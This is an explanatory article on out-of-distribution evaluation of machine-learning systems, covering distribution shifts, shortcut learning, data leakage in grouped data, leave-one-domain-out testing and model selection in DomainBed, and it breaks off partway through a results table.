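# Testing AI systems on domains they were not trained on, and the failures that average benchmark scores hide

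## What a test score does and does not say about new conditions

Out-of-distribution evaluation tests a machine-learning system on data from a source or condition absent from its training data, such as a different hospital, microphone, group of speakers or kind of text. It supplements the ordinary test, in which developers randomly split one dataset, train on most of it and measure performance on the rest. The ordinary test is easy to run and statistically sound, but its result holds only for more data of the same kind. A system that does well on it can still fail at a new hospital, and an average over many hospitals can hide that failure.

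For example, a voice assistant trained on studio recordings of people reading commands into a good microphone might score 95% on its developers' test. If a bank wants its customers to use the assistant over the telephone, it needs to know how often the assistant will understand them, and the 95% score may not help it estimate that.

### Training, validation and test data

Suppose developers have 10,000 studio recordings by 50 speakers, each labeled with the correct command. They shuffle the recordings and split them into three sets. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels in the training data, say 8,000 recordings. The developers use the validation data, 1,000 recordings, to choose between candidate models. In an example from Runestone Academy, which hosts online textbooks, a team uses validation data to choose between decision trees and neural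 networks. The last 1,000 recordings are the test data, which the developers don't use until every choice is final. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

Holding out test recordings works because the finished classifier does not depend on them. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that the classifier's error on them is therefore a plain sample mean. The training recordings shaped the classifier, so its error on those is a biased estimate, usually too low.

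Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the sample mean as an estimate of the expected error, which is the average error over an unlimited supply of examples from one fixed distribution. They give three conditions for reading a test score this way: the test data must be independent of the model, drawn independently from a single distribution, and numerous enough. A random split nearly guarantees independence from the model and a common distribution. As for quantity, with 950 correct answers out of 1,000, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the developers can report 95% give or take 1.4 points.

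That margin does not account for telephone speech. Ten times as many studio recordings in the test set would shrink it to about 0.4 points but give the bank no information about how the system performs over the telephone. The margin does not even cover a 51st speaker in the same studio, because shuffling by recording puts all 50 voices into all three parts of the data. Princeton University's introductory text on machine learning states that a model's predictions are valid only for data from the distribution that the model was fitted on. This rule is too pessimistic as a forecast, since many models do work on other data, but it correctly describes what a random split has established.

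### Domains and the ways they differ

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, define a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, which specifies how often each input occurs with each label. Nobody can write down that distribution for telephone calls, so in practice a domain is a set of data that shares a source or condition, such as one telephone channel, one speaker, one hospital or one dataset.

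Data are in-distribution if they come from the same domains as the training data and were sampled in the same way. They are out-of-distribution if they come from a different domain or mix of domains. Both terms depend on the training set. For example, telephone audio is out-of-distribution for the studio-trained assistant but in-distribution for a rival trained on the same calls. A distribution shift is any difference between a system's training data and the data it is tested or used on.

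Here *p* is the training distribution and *q* is the new one. A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y), and the standard kinds of shift come from changing one factor while the other stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating how common each class is, defines these shifts precisely.

In covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). The telephone line cuts off high frequencies and adds noise, so the assistant receives sounds that were rare or absent in its training data, but a given sound still means what it meant before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

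Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, is a change in how often each label occurs: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). For example, every speaker in the studio read every command equally often, but callers to a bank often ask for their balance and almost never ask for music.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, so that q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x) while q(x) = p(x). In the studio data, the word "home" was a request for the main menu, but the bank wants it to lead to home loans. Somebody has to supply new labels, because the same sound now has a different correct answer and making the model more resistant to noise won't help.

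Covariate shift and label shift are harder to distinguish than their definitions suggest. Suppose a muffled clip is equally likely to result when a speaker says "pay" and when a speaker says "play". In the studio, where the two commands are equally common, "pay" is the correct reading half the time. If the bank's callers say "pay" nine times as often as "play", it is correct 90% of the time. The words sound the same as before, but q(y | x), the probability of a label given a clip, has changed because by Bayes' rule it depends on how common the labels are. This could not happen if every clip had only one possible label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that the covariate shift and label shift assumptions can both hold in that case. The chapter uses the direction of causation to choose between them, and treats medical diagnosis as label shift because diseases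 cause symptoms.

The vocabulary also varies between authors. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes at test time, such as a caller's request that was not on the list of commands. Real moves also rarely involve only one kind of shift. The bank's telephone service involves all three at once, and nobody could tell from a fall in the score how much each contributed.

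### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training domains but not in others. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned position rather than shape.

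At least three rules would have solved the original task: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give correct answers on a test set with the same layout, so the score doesn't show which rule a model learned. Testing the model on pictures that break the link between position and label can show this. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that and the hospital's pneumonia rate.

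The studio could produce the same problem by accident. Suppose the engineers recorded every "emergency" command on one afternoon when the ventilation was humming. The hum would predict the label in the training, validation and test data, so a model that detects the hum would get those commands right on the random split. Telephone calls lack that hum, so the model would miss emergency commands there. Collecting more data may not fix this, because even very large datasets usually contain systematic regularities of this sort, as Geirhos and colleagues argue.

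### From dataset bias to domain generalisation

Image recognition researchers were already worried about such regularities when Torralba and Efros (2011) measured their effect in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained a classifier to guess which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Their best classifier was right 39% of the time and was still improving as they added data, even though the makers of most of the collections had aimed for variety.

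"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" trained a car classifier on each of six image collections and tested every classifier on all six. It measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. The score of the classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell by 73% on the other collections, while that of the one trained on PASCAL fell by 7%. For pictures of people, the classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other collections (33.9%) than on ImageNet itself (20.7%), largely because two of the others were easy, and it scored 76.7% and 61.0% on those. So the difference between the two scores depends on how difficult the new data are as well as how unfamiliar they are. The classifiers are now outdated, but training on one source and testing on another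 is still the basic design.

*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) treated the problem of new conditions formally, using the example of sorting the cells in a blood sample by type. The distribution of the measurements differs between patients, and experts have labelled the cells of past patients but not those of the next one. The paper models each patient as a distribution drawn at random from a distribution over distributions, which allows a statistical analysis of the error on a new patient. Its bound on the difference between the average error on the training patients and the expected error on a new one goes to zero only as the number of patients grows, however many cells each patient contributes. In an experiment with 10 people's samples for training and 25 for testing, the new method barely improved on simply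 pooling all the training data (it misclassified 2.29% of test cells, against 2.32%), and the paper's lasting contribution was the way it set up the problem.

Muandet and colleagues took up the blood-cell problem in 2013 under the name of domain generalisation, and contrasted it with domain adaptation. The two differ in what the developer has from the target domain, the place where the system will work:

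- In domain adaptation the developer has some target data, either unlabelled examples or a few labelled ones, and uses them to adjust the model. For the assistant this might be a month of untranscribed calls to the bank.
- In domain generalisation the developer has nothing from the target domain. There may be labelled recordings from a studio, a car and a kitchen, but no telephone calls.

Muandet and colleagues objected to adaptation because a laboratory would have to repeat it for every new patient. Generalisation avoids the repetition but needs a stronger assumption. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that, without data from the target domain, one must assume that some statistical regularity holds across both the training domains and the new one.

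The border between the two is not quite settled. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) define domain generalisation as having no *labelled* data from the new problem, and the 2011 method uses a new patient's whole unlabelled sample before it classifies any cell. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow no target data of any kind during training. The stricter rule is safer for testing. If the developers tuned the assistant on telephone calls, labelled or not, a good telephone score is evidence of how it handles telephone calls, but weak evidence of how it will handle the next unfamiliar channel. The usual strict test, leave-one-domain-out evaluation, keeps each domain out of training in turn.

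### Four measures of performance

Researchers use different performance measures for different tasks. Some apply to classifiers that give each input a score, such as a detector that classifies a sound as a command if the sound's score exceeds a threshold.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that are correct | 950 of 1,000 commands right = 95% |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance | Commands score 0.9 and 0.4, other sounds 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1: the command is higher in 5 of 6 pairs = 0.83 |
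| Equal error rate (EER) | Error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent | 6 of 100 commands missed, 60 of 1,000 other sounds accepted = 6% |
| Word error rate (WER) | Substitutions, deletions and insertions, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript | "Turn the kitchen lights off" becomes "turn kitchen light off please": 3 errors / 5 words = 60% |

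Higher values are better for accuracy and AUC, and lower values are better for the two error rates. Word error rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of words that nobody spoke.

Neither AUC nor equal error rate depends on the threshold that the system actually uses, so both can stay the same when the system starts failing in a new domain. Suppose the telephone line lowers every score in the table's AUC example by 0.1. The order of the scores does not change, so the AUC is still 0.83. The equal error rate does not change either, because whoever computes it picks the threshold afterwards, using the correct labels. But a detector with its threshold fixed at 0.35, which accepted both commands in the studio, now rejects the one whose score fell from 0.4 to 0.3.

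### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any conclusion beyond the expected error needs further assumptions as well as the score, and that whoever draws the conclusion has to state those assumptions and give evidence for them. They use "external validity" to mean that scores stay stable when the data or the set-up change in relevant ways. For the bank, the main assumption is that whatever the assistant uses to recognise a command is preserved over the telephone line, and the 95% score is no evidence for that.

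*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) belongs to a line of work that bounds a model's error in a new domain by its error in the original domain plus a measure of the shift between them. If the bank knew that this measure was small, it could expect the studio score to hold for telephone calls. But estimating it requires telephone data, and estimating the part that reflects concept shift requires labelled telephone data, which the bank could use to test the assistant directly. The practical alternative is to hold out domains that the developers already have, see how far performance falls on each, and argue that the telephone resembles them. That resemblance is also an assumption, but evidence can support or weaken it. The bank's problem raises the general question of when a good average score justifies a claim about conditions in which nobody has tested the system.

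## Choosing which domains to hold out

Developers can hold out speakers, microphones, hospitals, months or whole datasets, and each choice tests a different claim. It is easiest to write down the claim first and then choose the split that tests it. If a bank wants to know whether its voice assistant will understand new speakers, the developers have to keep every recording by some of the speakers out of training. To test whether it will work over the telephone, they have to hold out a whole channel, meaning the equipment and line that a voice passes through. To test whether it will work next year, they should train on recordings made before some date and test on later ones.

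Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the test split should match how a clinical model will be used. A model that diagnoses new patients needs a split by patient, and one that will move from clinic to clinic needs a split by clinic. A model that predicts how a known patient will fare may train on that patient's records, but the test records must come from a later time.

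| Claim: the system will work | Unit to hold out | What a random split would leak |
|---|---|---|
| for new users or patients | All data from some people | Voice, gait or anatomy that identifies a person, and with it the person's label |
| on new equipment | All data from some microphones, telephone channels or scanners | The noise and frequency response of each device |
| in new places | All data from some sites | Each site's equipment, working habits and mix of cases |
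| in the future | Everything after a date | Later records of the same people and events |
| on new kinds of material | Whole datasets, or a whole category of datasets | Wording, layout and labelling habits of each source |
| for new users on new equipment | Some people and some devices together | Both the people and the devices |

The claim also determines whether an overlap between training and test data counts as leakage. In *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026), a paper on measuring blood pressure without a cuff, the main split puts data from every participant in both the training and test sets. The paper justifies this as a way to compare models within a defined group, and adds three separate analyses of generalisation. The bank could use the same kind of split if each customer had to record a few phrases before using the assistant.

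### Leakage through groups

Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model during training. It happens easily when the data come in groups, such as many recordings of one person, because a random split puts part of each group in both the training and test sets. Saeb and colleagues give an example with four people and ten measurements of each one's walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor predictor of the disease here, and a model would be right about half the time on a new person. But if some measurements of every person are in the training data, a model can score 100% by recognising each person from their speed and learning, for example, that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill.

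To measure the effect on real data, Saeb and colleagues used 10,299 smartphone sensor records, each covering 2.56 seconds, from 30 people walking, sitting, standing, lying down or climbing up or down stairs. They trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) to name the activity. They tested it by cross-validation, which splits the data into folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. Subject-wise validation kept all of a person's records in one fold, while record-wise validation shuffled records across folds regardless of person. With two people and two folds, the subject-wise error was 27%. It fell to 9% with 30 people, and to about 7% with 30 folds. The record-wise error was 2% with two people and hardly changed as more were added. A developer with data from two people could therefore have reported a 2% error for a model that gets 27% of a new person's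 records wrong.

Because Saeb and colleagues used simulated patients, they could generate ten new ones and measure the true error. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error and the record-wise estimate was far too low, although the difference shrank with more patients because individuals became harder to recognise. The researchers also reviewed 62 papers on predicting clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, 28 of which used record-wise validation. Among the 47 papers that reported a usable figure, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise validation and 13.0% with subject-wise validation. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the papers covered different problems.

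Max Little, who reviewed the study, objected to its advice in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). He argued that people differ so much that a split by person gives the training and test data different distributions. The score is then not a consistent estimate of the error, and the model may do badly because part of the pattern is missing from its training data. Saeb and colleagues answered that a diagnostic model will meet new people, so the test has to contain new people, and that a record-wise test would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of someone's nose. Their answer seems right for out-of-distribution testing, which is meant to measure the mismatch Little describes. But Little is also right that if all the healthy participants are younger than the ill ones, a model can go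 by age, and a split by person won't expose it.

Researchers still often put data from the same person in both the training and test sets. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. In 41 of them, segments of one person's recording were in both sets. Another common error was using the test data to help choose the input features. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for evaluations with either kind of leakage and 86% for those with neither.

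Racz and Csukly then ran several kinds of model on three public datasets, splitting the data once by segment and once by person. A convolutional network's accuracy was 4 to 28 percentage points lower with the split by person, though the smallest of these losses was not statistically significant. An ensemble of decision trees lost 13 to 33 points. Pretraining did not protect against the error, as a recent EEG foundation model, a large network pretrained on many other EEG recordings, lost 23 points on average. On the smallest dataset, with 28 people, its accuracy fell from 98% to 73%.

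Testing a model on people who also appear in its training data can make a useless model look slightly useful. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 5,875 voice recordings by 42 people. R², the share of the variation in severity that the model accounts for, was 0.105 when they split the data by recording and −0.037 when they split it by person, which is worse than predicting the average severity for everybody. In a second dataset, the AUC for telling patients from healthy people fell from 0.892 to 0.780. The two tests there also weighted the classes differently, so leakage may not explain the whole fall.

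*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* shows how a classifier can score well on diagnosis just by recognising people. The study trained a classifier to identify people from their EEG without giving it any diagnoses, then looked up the diagnosis of each person it identified. This gave an AUC of 1.000 for depression. A model trained on the diagnoses and tested on new people still reached 0.959, so the data did contain a signal of depression, but a random split could not have shown how strong it was.

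Leakage can also lead developers to pick the model that does worse on new subjects. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, a support vector machine had 90.0% accuracy and a convolutional network had 75.2% when segments of one child's recording could be in both the training and test sets. On new children, the support vector machine's accuracy fell to 65.6% and the network's only to 72.7%.

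How much overlap between training and test data raises accuracy depends on what the two sets share. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting a single person's data by session or block, because trials recorded close together share slow drifts in the signal. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) replaced shuffled trials with consecutive blocks in brain recordings made with near-infrared light, which lowered mean accuracy from 59.9% to 58.6% and left the ranking of the models almost unchanged. *CoupleFlow* (2026), a study of identifying from EEG which speaker a listener is attending to, tested two kinds of overlap. Playing the same story in training and test trials raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points. Putting parts of a single trial in both sets raised it by 16.7 to 31.5 points, because electrode contact and posture stay much the same within a trial and the correct answer does not change.

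Near-duplicates cause the same problem as groups. Neighbouring slices of a brain scan look much alike, and the review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes a dataset on which splitting by slice gave 94% accuracy and splitting by person gave 66%. Developers can also create near-duplicates with MixUp, a technique that makes extra training examples by blending two existing ones. *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* compared blending within the training data with blending that could draw on test examples. The second raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 27 to 33 points. The training sets were not exactly the same size, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

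Developers can prevent most leakage between training and test data by working in the right order. They should first label each recording with its speaker, device, site and date, then split the recordings by the chosen label, and only then cut them into segments, select features or generate synthetic examples. They should also check for copies of the same recording on both sides of the split, since a clip may be in two collections under different names.

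### One held-out unit does not stand for another

A model that works on new people may still fail on a new task. *REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2026; revised from a 2025 preprint) estimated whether a person's mental workload was high or low during a task, using signals such as heartbeat, breathing, sweat and eye movement. The study had 96 sessions with 83 participants and used four tasks: a driving simulator, the video games *Overcooked! 2* and *Hogwarts Legacy*, and the n-back test, in which people watch a series of symbols and report when one matches the symbol *n* steps earlier.

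Oppelt and colleagues' ordinary test was already stricter than a random split, because it kept all of a participant's data in one fold. Their largest models, trained on all four tasks, had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 on unseen participants. The researchers then removed one task at a time from both training and model selection. For comparison, they trained a model on the removed task alone, and tested both models on participants neither had seen.

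| Target task | AUC, trained on the target task | AUC, target task removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-back | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.053 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.784 | 0.719 | 0.065 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.878 | 0.786 | 0.092 |
| Driving | 0.879 | 0.411 | 0.468 |

A smaller version of the same network lost 0.05 to 0.07 on the first three tasks and 0.48 on driving. An AUC of 0.41 is below chance. The low-workload examples in the driving data were all periods of rest, so the model tended to rank resting as more demanding than driving. The average distance between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies also rose from 0.07 to 0.45. When trained on all four tasks, the smaller network scored 0.845 on new drivers, so the failure came from the lack of other people's driving data and not from mixing the tasks. The test on unseen participants did not reveal this failure because driving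 was always among the training tasks.

The driving and gaming sessions came from two separate studies with different participants, recording periods and set-ups, so the change of study might have caused part of the loss. Oppelt and colleagues could check this because both studies had used the n-back test. When they trained on one study and tested on the other, the AUC on n-back fell by 0.09 to 0.22 even though the task was the same. They estimate that the change of study explains about a fifth of the loss on driving and most of the loss on the games.

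Other systems transfer much better. *LeCoder*, a program that classifies the errors people make in word-production tasks, had an average accuracy of 88.6% and 86.9% on unseen participants within two datasets. In tests across the datasets, its accuracy was 85.0% and 86.4%. Accuracy on new people was therefore a fairly good guide to accuracy on a new dataset, though it took both tests to show this.

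### How coarse the domains should be, and how many are needed

Suppose the bank's developers have three collections of telephone calls, all from one call centre. If they hold out one collection and train on the other two, the training data still includes audio from that call centre's lines. Holding out all telephone audio is a better test of how the assistant handles an unfamiliar channel, but it removes more training data and leaves fewer domains to rotate through the test. If the model was pretrained on web data, that data may already have included telephone audio, even when the developers hold out the whole category.

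Testing how a system handles a combination of changes requires a separate split. If 50 speakers have each recorded every command through four channels, there are 200 pairs of speaker and channel. The developers hold out ten speakers and one channel, train on the other 40 speakers over the other three channels (120 pairs), and test on the ten new speakers over the new channel. Of the 70 pairs in neither set, 30 have a new speaker on a familiar channel and 40 have a familiar speaker on a new channel. The developers can use these to measure how much each change lowers performance alone, and whether the two together lower it by more than the sum of the separate drops.

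In REVELIO, the loss when both the game and the study were new was roughly the sum of the losses when only one was new. When Oppelt and colleagues removed only *Overcooked! 2*, the model still trained on other data from the gaming study, and the loss was 0.065. When they removed the whole gaming study, so that both were new, the loss was 0.261. On n-back, where only the study was new, it was 0.216. For *Hogwarts Legacy*, the loss was 0.092 when only the game was new and 0.303 when both were. A claim about a new game in a new laboratory would need to be based on the larger figures.

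The number of domains needed varies, but it helps to count domains rather than examples. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to validation methods, works through an EEG-like dataset with 20 segments from each of 30 people. Accuracy was 97.0% when the data were split by segment and 71.0% when each person in turn was left out, with results for individual people ranging from 50% to 95%. Counting the 600 segments overstates how much is known about new people, because the segments come from only 30 people, who differ widely.

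A small set of held-out domains can miss the ones where a system fails. Suppose a system fails in one out of ten of the conditions it will encounter, and the developers pick *n* held-out domains at random from those conditions. The probability that they miss every failing condition is 0.9ⁿ, which is 66% for four domains and 35% for ten. It takes 29 domains to bring it below 5%. Real developers use the domains they have instead of picking at random, and those are probably the easier ones to collect. A version of REVELIO with only n-back and the two games would have shown modest losses and no collapse.

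When there are many small domains, such as speakers, it is better to hold out several at once. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer in Little and colleagues, advises against leaving out one sample at a time because such a small test set measures the error poorly. He recommends using many splits, with 10% to 20% of the data in each test set. With only four channels, however, the developers have little choice but to leave out one at a time and look at all four results.

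The number of training domains also matters. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, call leave-one-domain-out evaluation unreliable on its own because it always trains on every domain but one. They suggest adding training domains step by step, and also swapping domains while keeping the number the same, to see how far the result depends on the selection. In REVELIO it depended heavily on the selection. With the amount of data held equal, training on several tasks raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.51 compared with training on driving alone, which transfers badly to the other tasks. Most of the other comparisons showed little difference, and when driving was the target, the extra tasks often made the results worse. Training on several tasks significantly beat the best single task in only one of eight comparisons.

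### Checking that the domains differ

Two datasets with different names may be so similar that holding one out tests very little. One check is to train a classifier to guess which dataset each example came from, as Torralba and Efros did with image collections. If the classifier does no better than chance on new examples, holding out one of the datasets is probably not a much stricter test than a random split.

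Oppelt and colleagues applied the check to the features inside their workload models, testing whether a classifier could use them to tell which of the two studies a recording came from. They used only n-back recordings, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the task, and tested it on participants it had not seen, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising the person. Both precautions matter for any such test. The classifier identified the study with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.81. Datta and Miranda Soberanis took a similar precaution with a blood dataset. They looked only at patients, so that differences in diagnosis couldn't reveal the recruitment wave, and still found traces of it. The check is also useful for prompt classifiers, where the source dataset can reveal the label.

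A high score on this check does not mean that the system will fail, because the domains may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the task. A low score doesn't guarantee safety either, because the classifier uses only the inputs and so can't detect concept shift. The bank's "home", for example, would sound the same in both domains. Developers still have to run the held-out test to find out how much a difference affects performance. When Oppelt and colleagues trained on men and tested on women, or the reverse, they found no significant change in 22 of 24 comparisons.

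### Natural and artificial shifts

The domains so far have been natural ones, which differ because people collected them in different circumstances. Developers can also make a domain artificially, for instance by filtering the high frequencies out of the studio recordings and adding noise. This takes little work and needs no new labels. The words and speakers stay the same, so any fall in the score must come from the filter or the noise, and the developers can increase each in steps to find where the assistant begins to fail. Colored MNIST, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues review, is also artificial. Its makers coloured pictures of handwritten digits red or green so that colour correlated with the label in training, then reversed the correlation in the test, so a model that fails the test has relied on colour.

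Such a test is limited to the changes its makers thought of. Real callers interrupt themselves, talk over a television and speak differently to a bank than they would in a studio, and a filter reproduces none of this. A natural domain includes all of these behaviours, even if the developers don't know they matter. Zhang and colleagues note that WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, was built because the usual test datasets under-represented such shifts.

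When a model fails on a natural domain, though, it can be hard to tell why. In the REVELIO data, scores fall when the study changes, but the participants, the recording period and the set-up all changed together, and Oppelt and colleagues say they can't separate the causes. A compromise is to select real data so that a suspected shortcut stops working. Varoquaux describes a project that estimated people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner and movement affects the image, so the researchers tested the model on a subset of real scans in which age and movement were uncorrelated. The bank's developers could similarly select recordings in which the ventilation hum is uncorrelated with the "emergency" command, if they have enough "emergency" recordings without the hum and enough other commands with it.

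## Running a leave-one-domain-out test and selecting the model

Once the developers have divided their data into domains, they can test on each domain in turn with a model trained without it. The only difficult step is choosing one model from many candidates without looking at the held-out domain. How they choose can change which training method looks best.

### The procedure and its cost

Let D₁, …, D_K be the K domains, H the number of settings the developers try, and S the number of times they repeat the whole test. A setting is a combination of values, such as the learning rate and batch size, that the developers fix before training starts.

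1. Before any training, fix the domains, the performance measure, the range of settings and the rule for selecting a model.
2. Draw H settings at random from that range.
3. Set domain Dᵢ aside. Split every other domain into a training part (say 80%) and a validation part (20%).
4. Train one model with each setting on the training parts of all domains except Dᵢ.
5. Select one of the H models by the rule from step 1, using no data from Dᵢ.
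6. Test the selected model on Dᵢ and record its score, aᵢ.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for i = 1, …, K.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until there are S complete runs, making every random choice anew. Average each aᵢ over the runs, and report all K averages as well as their mean.

Each of the K scores comes from a different model, trained on K − 1 domains. Developers normally deploy another model, trained on all K domains, so the scores are evidence about the training procedure and only indirectly about the deployed model.

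The procedure takes K × H × S training runs, where K is the number of domains, H the number of settings and S the number of repeats. A voice assistant with recordings from four channels, trained with 20 settings and three repeats of each, needs 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 runs.

The number of training runs rises if the selection rule is itself a leave-one-domain-out test. For each test domain and each setting, the developers then train K − 1 models, each of which leaves out one more domain, and then retrain with the winning setting on all K − 1 domains. This takes K × S × (H × (K − 1) + 1) runs, or 732 in the example. If the developers try the same settings for every test domain, they can use each selection model twice. A model trained without D₁ and D₂ can help select a setting for the test on D₁, with D₂ as validation data, and for the test on D₂, with D₁ as validation data. The total then falls to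 S × (H × K(K − 1)/2 + K), or 372. With ten domains instead of four, the plain procedure takes 600 runs, and leave-one-domain-out selection takes 5,430 without this reuse and 2,730 with it.

### Three ways to select a model

In an ordinary test, the validation and test data come from the same distribution, so the model that does best on one usually does well on the other. This may not hold when the test data come from a held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz complained that some papers on domain generalisation did not explain how the settings were chosen, so the researchers may have used the test data to choose them. They argued that selection is itself a learning problem, because it needs an assumption about how the new domain relates to the training domains, and that anyone who proposes a training method should therefore specify a selection method with it.

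"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares three selection methods in DomainBed, a software testbed for domain generalisation. The DomainBed results here come from the first version of the paper, dated July 2020, unless another source is named.

Training-domain validation pools the validation data from all the training domains and picks the model with the highest accuracy on it. This method relies on the new domain resembling the training domains, and it misleads when a shortcut works in all of them but not in the new one. In Colored MNIST, for example, the task is to sort coloured handwritten digits into two classes. A digit's shape gives the right class 75% of the time in every domain, while a rule based on colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in two of the domains but only 10% in the third. Validation on the first two domains therefore favours models that rely on colour. A model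 trained in the standard way and selected by this method classified 10.0% of the third domain correctly.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is the inner loop described above. It picks the setting with the best average accuracy on held-out training domains. It assumes that the training domains and the new one are all drawn from one population of domains, as in the 2011 paper on blood samples. This seems closer to the real problem, but it works poorly when there are few domains. Colored MNIST has only two training domains once the test domain is removed, so each inner model trains on just one. Under this method, plain training's accuracy on the two easier domains fell from about 73% to about 46%, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the domain with the reversed colours was then one of the two used for selection, and a model that had learned the colour rule in one of them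 failed badly in the other.

The oracle method selects the model using labelled data from the test domain. This assumes that developers will have such data, and if they do, the score describes a system tuned to that domain rather than one new to it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject it as a valid benchmarking method. They included it to see how much scores might improve with better selection, and limited it to 20 evaluations on the test domain per training method, one for each setting.

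Oracle selection can also inflate a score by luck if developers use the same examples to select a setting and report its score. Suppose all 20 settings would be right on 80% of telephone calls in the long run, but each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will then be about 83.7% on average. DomainBed avoids this by selecting on 20% of the test domain's data and scoring on the other 80%, so its oracle gains mostly come from settings that suit the domain.

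Colored MNIST shows how much can depend on the selection method. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to find features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. With training-domain validation, IRM averaged 51.8% over the three domains and plain training averaged 52.0%. With the oracle, IRM averaged 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. Some IRM settings did produce models that relied less on colour, but validation on the training domains could not identify them.

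The selection method mattered less on more ordinary data. Plain training averaged 67.0% over seven datasets with training-domain validation, 63.8% with the inner loop and 68.9% with the oracle. Colored MNIST alone accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the first two figures. On real photographs, the oracle's largest gain was 5.5 points, on pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras. Training-domain validation is a reasonable default because it takes little compute and did at least as well as the inner loop, but it does not protect against a shortcut that all the training domains share.

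### What DomainBed found

DomainBed's main purpose was to test whether specialised methods for domain generalisation work better than empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the plain training method that pools the data from all training domains and minimises the average error. By 2020, researchers had published dozens of alternatives to ERM, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and selection methods.

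Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran plain training and eight specialised methods under the same conditions. Four of the eight try to make the model's internal features similar across domains. The other four include one that gives more weight to domains with large errors, one that trains on blends of examples from different domains, and IRM. For the datasets of photographs and drawings, every method started from ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on the ImageNet collection, and used the same random cropping, flipping and recolouring of the training images. For each test domain, they tried 20 randomly chosen settings of each method. They repeated the entire study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that the error bars would also reflect chance in the search.

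They trained 45,900 networks, or 85 for each combination of method, setting and repeat. The seven datasets contain 31 domains and 57 pairs of domains, so leaving out each domain and each pair once would take 88 networks per combination, which is close to the number they trained.

The table gives the accuracy of plain training on held-out domains, with training-domain validation.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | Average | Lowest domain | Highest domain |
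|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 relations of colour to label | 70,000 | 2 | 52.0% | 10.0% (colours reversed) | 73.2% |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 | 98.0% | 95.6% (0°) | 99.1% (45°) |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 | 77.4% | 63.3% (LabelMe) | 97.6% (Caltech101) |
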